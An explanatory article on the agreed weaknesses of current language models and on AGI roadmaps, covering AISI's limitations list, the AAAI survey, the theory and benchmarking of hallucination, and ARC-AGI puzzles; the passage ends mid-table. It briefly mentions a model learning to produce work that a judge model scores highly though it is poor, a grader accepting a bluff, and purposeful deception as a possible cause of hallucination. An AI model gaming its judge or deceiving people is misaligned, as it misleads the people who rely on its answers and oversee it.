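# Agreed weaknesses of current AI systems and the roadmaps for overcoming them

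## Agreed weaknesses and what a roadmap contains

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some researchers expect language models to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system that matches people across most cognitive work, while others expect the approach to stop yielding progress. The two camps agree much more about the models' current weaknesses. Language models state falsehoods with confidence, stop learning once training ends, misread images, become less reliable on long tasks and show poor judgment when answers are hard to check.

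A shortfall like these is an agreed weakness if it is repeatable and researchers with opposing views accept it as real, even if they disagree about its cause or cure. A roadmap starts from such weaknesses, proposes remedies in order, and describes the progress to expect, often with dates. Fortune (2025) reported that one such expectation, the early arrival of AGI, helps to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and energy.

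### How a model learns, and when it stops

Several of the weaknesses trace back to the way developers build the models. The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. For a text of T tokens, training pushes down the average loss:

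L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given all earlier tokens)

A model that always gave the true next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. No model achieves this, but as training lowers the loss, the weights come to encode a lot of grammar, facts and patterns of argument, because these help predict text.

AI models have become predictably more capable as their size, training data and computing power have grown. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), report that since 2010 the number of weights in leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year, the training data 2.6-fold, and the computing power for training more than fourfold. Researchers call the regular relationships between scale and capability scaling laws, but these are patterns in past data, and no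 theory guarantees that further scaling will keep producing useful gains.

A pretrained network continues text but does not necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further, typically on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If a model solves a mathematics problem in four of 16 attempts, training makes the token sequences in those four slightly more probable and those in the other twelve slightly less probable. Over many problems, the model learns ways of working that nobody wrote out, such as checking a result before giving it.

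All of this depends on the score. Tasks are called verifiable when checking the result takes little effort and leaves little room for argument, as when a number is compared with an answer key or code is run against a set of tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) that researchers can more easily generate a robust reward signal where checking is easy, and that models had already reached expert level in some such domains, including mathematics and coding. A business strategy offers no such signal, because its results may take years to appear and even then nobody can say for certain which decision produced them. Developers can pay people to judge such work, but the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) called the cost of so many human evaluators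 a major bottleneck. They can also use a second model as the judge, but the first model may then learn to produce work that the judge scores highly even when it isn't good.

After training, developers normally freeze a model's weights and release it, so every request runs through the same weights. Information about a particular user or job has to fit into the context window, which is the text and other input the model can process at once. The model can learn a new rule or copy a new style within that window, and the software around it can save notes and feed them back in later. But unlike a person, who gains new skills from spending a month on a project, the model starts the next project with the same weights as before, plus any saved notes.

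### Errors, weaknesses and limits

A screenshot of a chatbot failing at a riddle proves little, because the developer may soon patch the chatbot's response to that riddle. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle with three doors. The standard version appeared so often in training data that models tended to give the standard answer even when someone had altered the puzzle and that answer no longer made sense. Developers patched the prompts that had drawn attention, but small changes to those prompts brought the failures back. According to the textbook, more than 25,000 people work full-time reviewing such failures and writing better answers.

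Those examples come from older models, but they suggest a test that still applies: changing the names, numbers and phrasing to see whether the failure returns. If it returns across variants and across models from different companies, it is a weakness. The test is also useful when a famous failure disappears, because the weakness behind it may remain.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, make the same point with a high jumper. An athlete who can jump two metres will clear any bar up to that height and fail above it. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is not much use without knowing how high the bars were. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system that fails predictably is easier to use than a stronger one that doesn't, since an organisation can place human checks where it expects failures.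 When they profiled six AI systems, scores varied more between cognitive abilities than between model families. This is some evidence that the gaps come from the technology the systems share rather than from faults in one product.

Saying that a weakness is a limit of the whole architecture, meaning the basic design of the network, is a much bigger claim than saying that current models have it. Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) asks whether researchers can address each constraint within the current paradigm or whether it is a structural gap that the paradigm cannot close. Showing that a model fails does not answer this question. For example, developers choose to freeze a model's weights after release, but nothing in a transformer prevents the weights from changing. The difficulty is letting a model keep learning from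 its work without damaging what it already does well, and a model's failure to remember last week's conversation does not prove that this is impossible.

Researchers can also agree on a weakness without agreeing on its cause. Everyone accepts that models hallucinate (present false statements as fact). AISI lists three possible explanations: a real gap in ability, training objectives that reward confident claims, and in some cases purposeful deception. Each would call for a different remedy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, treats the uneven performance of current systems as established, but attributes the explanation that they lack deep conceptual understanding only to "some scientists". Hobbs and colleagues likewise describe the theory that models mostly memorise and interpolate as disputed.

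### How the AI Security Institute made its list

Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues give the fullest account of how to draw up such a list in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, the AISI report behind the institute's public summary. They began with a target, a system able to automate most cognitive labour, which they called "AGI" for short, and asked what stood in the way as of September 2025. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with AISI's research unit. They identified eight limitations and an indicator of progress for each, made a first appraisal of the evidence, and suggested what further evidence would be relevant.

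The abstract sorts the limitations into broad groups of weak performance on certain types of task, too little reliability, too little adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. AISI published its summary on 23 October 2025 and arranged the findings under six headings, three of which concern types of task.

| Heading in AISI's summary | State of things in autumn 2025 | What would count as progress |
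|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Performance lagged behind mathematics and coding | Officially judged wins in contests that no program can grade, such as some essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People kept an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours | Longer tasks on benchmarks, a similar trend outside software, and signs of deliberate effort to stay on task |
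| Complex environments | Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and made no profit | Better results in field tests of this kind |
| Reliability | Models made occasional errors, often with confidence | Better scores on hallucination benchmarks and on long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | Models had no natural way to keep learning on the job | Better use of long contexts, and models that adapt their own weights outside the laboratory |
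| Original insight | AI-written papers mostly recycled ideas or chased dull ones | More AI-generated hypotheses that hold up, and papers in top journals |

The indicators vary widely in quality. A benchmark gives a number, though sometimes one of doubtful relevance. Winning an essay prize is a clear event, but it is only one event and depends on the jury's taste. "More hypotheses that hold up" cannot be judged without a baseline. The summary gives no pass mark for any indicator, so it is easier to see progress than to tell when a limitation is gone.

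Parts of the list also aged quickly. The forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* cites later figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person around 17 hours, 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of four minutes. "More than a few hours" was therefore out of date at a 50% success rate and far too generous at 99%, so any entry on such a list needs a date and a success rate.

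AISI mostly interviewed experts who think continued scaling of language models will be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future. It warns readers not to take the result for the full range of expert opinion. This selection probably biases the findings toward weaknesses of degree. Someone who expects scaling to work will tend to see limits on the length of tasks AI systems can complete and error rates that should fall, both of which fit existing trends. The interviews could easily miss a gap that needs a new kind of system, or record it only as a low score. The selection also makes the experts' concessions more telling. Most of them agreed that the failure to produce original scientific insight was a major shortcoming, and some thought AGI impossible without continual learning, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience after the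 main training has ended.

### Other lists, other samples

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a shorter list at an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems*, he named the lack of continual learning, weak long-term planning, and inconsistency, meaning that a system can excel in a complex domain and then make mistakes on simpler tasks. All three have a counterpart in AISI's summary. Hassabis had earlier said AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, so he expected researchers to close these gaps.

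The AAAI survey drew on a different population. AAAI ran it alongside a panel of 24 researchers and published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. In the best-known result, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

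The press often changed that wording. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* turned the result into a verdict on scaling up large language models, but "current AI approaches" also covers methods that have nothing to do with text. The proposition is otherwise modest, because a researcher can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect scaling plus two or three new ideas to produce it soon. The wording includes no date and no definition of AGI, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* noted that the field had no formal definition.

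The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% is a share of only those among the 475 respondents who chose to answer them. The figure is still good evidence that doubt was widespread among academic researchers in early 2025, but it is poor evidence about what any particular method can do.

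The two samples tend to favour opposite remedies, but the weaknesses they name overlap. AISI's interviewees mostly trusted in scaling. Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder's summary of the panel's view, current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack a structured memory for particular past events, and have gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Hobbs and colleagues also list continual learning and hallucination, and they add creativity, social interaction and physical tasks. None of AISI's six headings is about vision or robots, as expected in a study of cognitive labour.

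The four lists overlap, but they are not independent. Hobbs and colleagues thank Jonas Sandbrink, who co-wrote AISI's report, for his contribution. They also thank Stuart Russell, who sat on the AAAI panel, and Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to the panel's chapter on AGI. People who read the same papers and review each other's drafts will produce similar lists. A failure that anyone can reproduce is stronger evidence for an agreed weakness than the overlap is, and the lists are a guide to where to look for such failures.

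### The six parts of a roadmap

A list of weaknesses becomes a roadmap when its authors add several other things. A complete roadmap has six parts:

1. The diagnosis is an account of what current systems fail at and, ideally, why.
2. The measure is a scale, often a benchmark, on which the failure shows up as a number that can change.
3. The remedy is the proposed change to the training, the design or the surrounding software.
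4. The order is the sequence of steps, with a reason why one has to wait for another.
5. The date is the time by which the authors expect a step to be complete.
6. The test is a result, fixed in advance, that would show the roadmap to be right or wrong.

A remedy can improve benchmark scores without necessarily fixing the diagnosed weakness. For adaptability, AISI's summary gives a diagnosis (models do not learn on the job), measures (LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two benchmarks of how well a model handles long contexts) and candidate remedies (larger context windows, or methods that let a model revise its own weights). A model with a very large context window might do very well on both benchmarks while its weights never change. The scores alone cannot show whether this cures the weakness, because that depends on the diagnosis.

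Roadmaps omit the order of improvements more often than any other part, though simple arithmetic can sometimes supply it. AISI points out that small errors compound over many sequential steps. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 50% chance of completing 100 steps, it needs 99.3% reliability per step, and for 1,000 steps, 99.93%. On those assumptions, reliability has to improve before long tasks become feasible. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes, so a roadmap that puts self-correction first could be just as sound.

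A measure is also easy to confuse with a test. A benchmark score that rises every few months is a measure. It becomes a test once somebody writes down the predicted score, the deadline and the conditions, so that falling short counts against the forecast.

Many documents that look like roadmaps lack one or more of the six. Hassabis's remarks, as Digital Watch reported them, contain a diagnosis and a loose date. A 2009 workshop on human-level AI attempted a full roadmap but produced "only a nominal mapping of milestones", according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019). Scenario studies have dates but deliberately avoid prediction. Hobbs and colleagues describe four paths to 2030, from a plateau at roughly the level of 2025 to systems that match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, and assign no probabilities to them. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts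 five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. Such studies are useful to a ministry that has to prepare for several outcomes, but almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove them wrong.

### Four forms

Forecasters who do commit themselves usually do so in one of four ways, the first of which is to extend a trend. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every d months, then a length of h today becomes h × 2^(t/d) after t months. AISI's summary cites METR's estimate that d was about seven months for software tasks and concludes that models would handle month-long tasks, with 50% reliability, by 2030. Assuming a starting point of two hours, reaching a working month of 160 hours requires an 80-fold increase, or a little over six doublings. At seven months each, that takes about 44 months, which from autumn 2025 leads to the middle of 2029. This method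 needs no theory of why models fail or what will fix them, but its forecasts change whenever the trend does. In 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had become faster in its own tests of hacking skills and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends.

A second way is to score gaps. The forecaster divides intelligence into abilities, scores current systems on each and treats the distance to the human level as the work that remains. Hobbs and colleagues use nine capability indicators on a scale from 1 to 5. Prunty and colleagues use 18 capabilities and grade the demands of test questions from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5. A profile like this shows which abilities are weak, but adding up the scores can hide those weaknesses. High marks for knowledge can offset a near-absence of memory in the total, though the system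 will still fail at a job that needs both. Prunty and colleagues weight each capability by its importance for the task, using the judgements of 410 employees, and they caution that the resulting score does not establish whether a system reaches the level that the task demands.

A forecaster can also estimate a time for each gap and add the times together, as in the AI 2027 forecast. The forecaster then has to state which gaps exist and in what order they will be closed, and the total is very sensitive to both. If three gaps need 6, 9 and 18 months, the total is 33 months when each has to wait for the one before, but 18 months when researchers can work on all three at once. A gap missing from the list adds no time to the total, which makes the forecast too early.

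The last form is a series of dated milestones, such as OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher. Outsiders' ability to check that a company has reached a milestone depends on how precisely the company described it beforehand and on whether anyone else gets to judge if it has been met.

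## False answers given with confidence

Hallucination has a better-developed theory than most of the weaknesses on AISI's list. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining makes such errors likely, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

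### How pretraining produces falsehoods

The argument compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible errors. A language model can sort this pile: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

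error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because whenever there is a gap, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss. A model with a small δ is calibrated in the sense this proof requires.

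A model can missort a statement by placing an error above the threshold or a valid statement below it, and both mistakes lead to errors in writing. An error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least as often as it appears among the errors in the pile. When valid statements fall below the threshold, a calibrated model still puts about as much total probability there as those statements have in the training data. Each of them gets at most 1/|E|, and there are few of them compared with the errors, so most of that probability goes to errors. The bound has a factor of two because each half of the pile counts for only half of the sorting score. A model that missorts 10% of the pile will therefore write errors at least 20% of the time, less the two correction terms.

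Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy when they follow a pattern, as spelling does, but impossible when they don't, as with birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next observation will be new at roughly the share of observations seen only once. So about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never read, and for each of them 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms (other than δ) come to about one percentage point, which leaves an expected error rate of at least 19%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which holds for any network architecture,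 even if the training data contain no errors.

Some errors come from how text is split into tokens. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spells the word out and reliably gets the right answer. Better reasoning can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply facts missing from the training text, such as a person's birthday.

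### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The 2023 paper's proof that models must hallucinate covers only calibrated models, and developers can train a model away from calibration in this sense. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample. A program that answers a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

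In another proof, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the theory of computation to show that every model must hallucinate on some questions. They count any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination. Given a list of all possible models, they define the right answers to differ from the first model's output on one question, from the second model's on another, and so on. But by this definition "I don't know" is usually a hallucination too, so the proof has little bearing on a model that can abstain. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts that such failures must exist but argues that they cannot explain the errors people see in practice.

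Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The program with the calculator is never wrong, but it is useless for most purposes. A model that rarely hallucinates is therefore mathematically possible, but it may have to withhold some answers that would have been right.

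To withhold answers that are probably wrong, a model needs some indication of which ones they are, and there is evidence that models have this. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, meaning that answers to which it gave 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Other researchers have found signals in models' internal activity that help to predict whether an answer is correct. At least part of the problem therefore arises after pretraining, when developers train the model further and grade its answers.

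### Grading that rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

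*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstains on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answers 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstains on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead, even though it makes nearly three times as many errors.

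Kalai and colleagues propose to charge for wrong answers. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1−t) points, while a right one earned 1 and "I don't know" earned 0. For a model with confidence p, the expected value of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, which does not fit its own formula). A guess at 60% confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, against +0.6 under ordinary grading.

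| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Guess at 60% confidence | Guess at 80% | Guess at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.50 |

Exams for people have worked this way, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Unlike earlier hallucination tests, the proposal states the threshold openly, because no single model can be best for every user when the penalty is hidden. It also changes the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the coding test SWE-bench, because another specialised test would do little while the main leaderboards still rewarded guesses.

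The scheme penalizes a wrong middle name as heavily as a wrong drug dose. It also suits questions with a single answer much better than requests for a biography, where one false sentence among fifty would make the whole response an error.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, built a benchmark around a similar idea. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Only an expert would be expected to know the answers, and one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A separate model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

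The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a threshold of t = 0.5. It also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. People often mistake it for the share of all answers that are false.

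The latest results, on version 1.1 of the test, differ widely between companies. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 28 October 2026) reports a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

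Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly. It answered about 11% of the other 42 wrongly, or roughly 5, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 37. Claude Opus 5.5 had a main score of 48 and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right, which together imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones in 100. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. If it got two-thirds of the questions right, its rate of 59% wrong answers on the rest would mean about 20 wrong answers in 100.

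Which model scores best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The scores below are calculated from the published rates, with the number of questions rounded.

| Model | Right, of 100 | Wrong, of 100 | Score if an error costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 | Costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 53 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

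Claude Opus 5.5 scores highest under ordinary grading, Carbon scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3, and Argon scores highest when it is 9. The models weren't told about these penalties, so the comparison is a little unfair to Opus, which might have abstained more if it had been told. This is the reason for stating the threshold in the instructions.

A low rate does not by itself make a model good. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon on the original version of the test; a month later, the model's rate on version 1.1 was 4%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are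 not comparable.

### Retrieval, abstention and a second check

Changing the grading gives developers a reason to reduce hallucinations, but they also need methods. The most familiar is retrieval, in which a model searches documents or the web and answers from what it finds. Retrieval supplies facts that the model's weights lack, and several studies have found that it reduces hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search doesn't settle the answer, ordinary grading still rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Models can also misreport the pages they find. According to Voronoi, tests by the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. Models that use retrieval also still need to recognise what they don't know. Jackson and colleagues note that badly calibrated models may search unnecessarily and fail to search when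 they should.

Training a model to abstain addresses that problem directly. The Gemini 4 results suggest how far it can go, but they also show a loss of accuracy. On the original test, Argon's accuracy was 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. Its main score of 42 was almost the same as Astra's 43, so the errors it avoided were worth about as much as the right answers it gave up. Abstaining doesn't give a model the facts it lacks, and teaching it more facts after pretraining isn't a simple solution. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), whom Kalai and colleagues cite, found that training on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

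Checking a model's answers can catch some of the remaining errors. The simplest check is to ask the model the same question several times. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the same person's birthday, it gave three different dates, which was good evidence that it didn't know. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of truth, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

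A stricter method is to check answers against source documents. Artificial Analysis does this for every piece of work in its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria. This method only helps where reliable documents exist, and the checker can also be wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn that a language model used as a grader may accept an incorrect bluff.

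### Forecasts that hallucination would soon end

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind then running the start-up Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) reported a similar prediction from a former Google AI researcher. Neither forecaster named a benchmark or a passing score, so what would have counted as success is partly open to dispute.

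Suleyman's forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading. In September 2025 OpenAI still described hallucination as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". Two months later, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The questions were deliberately hard, and everyday error rates were certainly lower, but these results show that the problem was not largely gone. A copy of the play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* shows the probability at 8% late that year.

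The Fortune prediction is harder to score because of the word "solvable". Someone could claim that the methods already existed by April 2025 and that developers had failed to use them. Suleyman's forecast in *Agents of action*, that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate", was safer because almost any improvement would satisfy it.

The pessimists were also too confident. The market's page quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who said of hallucination in 2023, "This isn't fixable." Her reason was that the technology did not match its proposed uses. Five wrong answers to 100 expert questions, without access to search, is far better than one would expect if nothing could be done, though it is not a complete fix.

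### A missing cure or a choice of reward

Google's models provide the best evidence on why the gap between companies is so large. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered 54% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 4 Argon, released ten months later, answered 50% correctly and had a rate of 15%. Wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to 7 or 8, with no gain in accuracy. The improvement came from Argon declining to answer far more often, not from greater knowledge, and Google achieved it within a year.

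OpenAI's models moved the other way, from a rate of 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company almost certainly knew about the problem, since its own researchers had published a diagnosis and a remedy fourteen months earlier. It may have judged that users prefer a model that tries to answer, which is a reasonable preference for some work. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) accepted that guessing can be useful in coding, where a programmer can run the result and discard it if it fails. A wrong citation in a legal brief is much more expensive. One court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that a model had invented. Small errors also add up in long automated tasks.

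Leaderboards have begun to change the incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on a low hallucination rate, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a model with Carbon's results, one more right answer per 100 questions adds about 0.09 points to the index, and one more wrong answer subtracts about 0.12. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above a threshold of just under 60%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although it affects a small part of the index and the threshold is implicit.

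Choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. No model on version 1.1 has had both the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68% accuracy in the autumn, ten points more than Carbon, but some of that lead may come from lucky guesses. Carbon gave ten more right answers per 100 than Argon and only about three more wrong ones, so developers can improve a model's knowledge while keeping most of its restraint.

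The evidence suggests that ordinary engineering will be enough to fix confident false answers to short factual questions, if developers accept that models will leave some questions unanswered. The evidence is weaker for long documents, because a model writing a forty-page brief has to decide what it knows sentence by sentence, and a benchmark of questions with one-line answers barely tests whether it can.

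## Puzzles with rules the model has not met before

Abstaining and looking up facts do little to help a model solve a kind of problem it has never seen. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that AI researchers were neglecting the ability to solve new kinds of problems because they measured skill at particular tasks. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a program almost any level of skill at chess, but it may be useless at every other game. People have to learn chess from scratch, so playing it well is evidence of an ability to learn in a person but not in a program.

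François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks. The definition accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

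In 2019, Chollet criticized deep learning in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, applied the same criticism to language models in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation argues that a model that has only been pretrained can recall and blend patterns from its training data but fails at elementary tasks it has never seen. Models that reason at length do better, but mostly in subjects they know well and where answers could be checked during training. The foundation adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject, which is probably too strong, since people also reason better about things they know.

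### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1) to measure this ability. It contains 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, followed by a new "before" grid. The test-taker gets three tries to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid with every cell correct. The puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet took to be close to innate, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They use no words or cultural knowledge.

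In one of his puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. A simplified version fits into a row of five cells:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | R · B · · | · R B · · |
| Example 3 | B · · · R | B R · · · |
| Test | · B · · R | ? |

The rule "Move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves only one cell. "Move red to the right until it touches blue" fits the first two examples but not the third. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits all three and gives · B R · · as the test answer.

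### A search over programs

Chollet suggested that a computer could solve such puzzles by writing programs. Developers would create a small programming language with operations for finding, moving, counting and reflecting objects. For each puzzle, the system would look for programs that turn every example input into the right output, reusing pieces of earlier solutions. It would then rank the candidates, for instance by simplicity or by a likelihood learned from past solutions, and run the top three on the test grid.

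Learning matters because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are 100^5, or ten billion, five-step programs. If a trained network could narrow each step to the ten most likely operations, only 100,000 would remain.

Chollet thought that a system with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. He also called this "highly speculative" and listed reasons for doubt, including that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else.

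### Three versions of the test

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through hand-written operations. Making language models larger did little to improve scores. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5%, and that December OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored much higher. Reasoning models now score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, according to *PotARCin* (2026).

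ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* put o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 below 3%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the still puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model earns

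level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. To score 100% overall, a model must finish every level of every game at least about as efficiently as the human baseline.

| Version | An early result | A recent result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, competition winner, 2020 | Nearly saturated |
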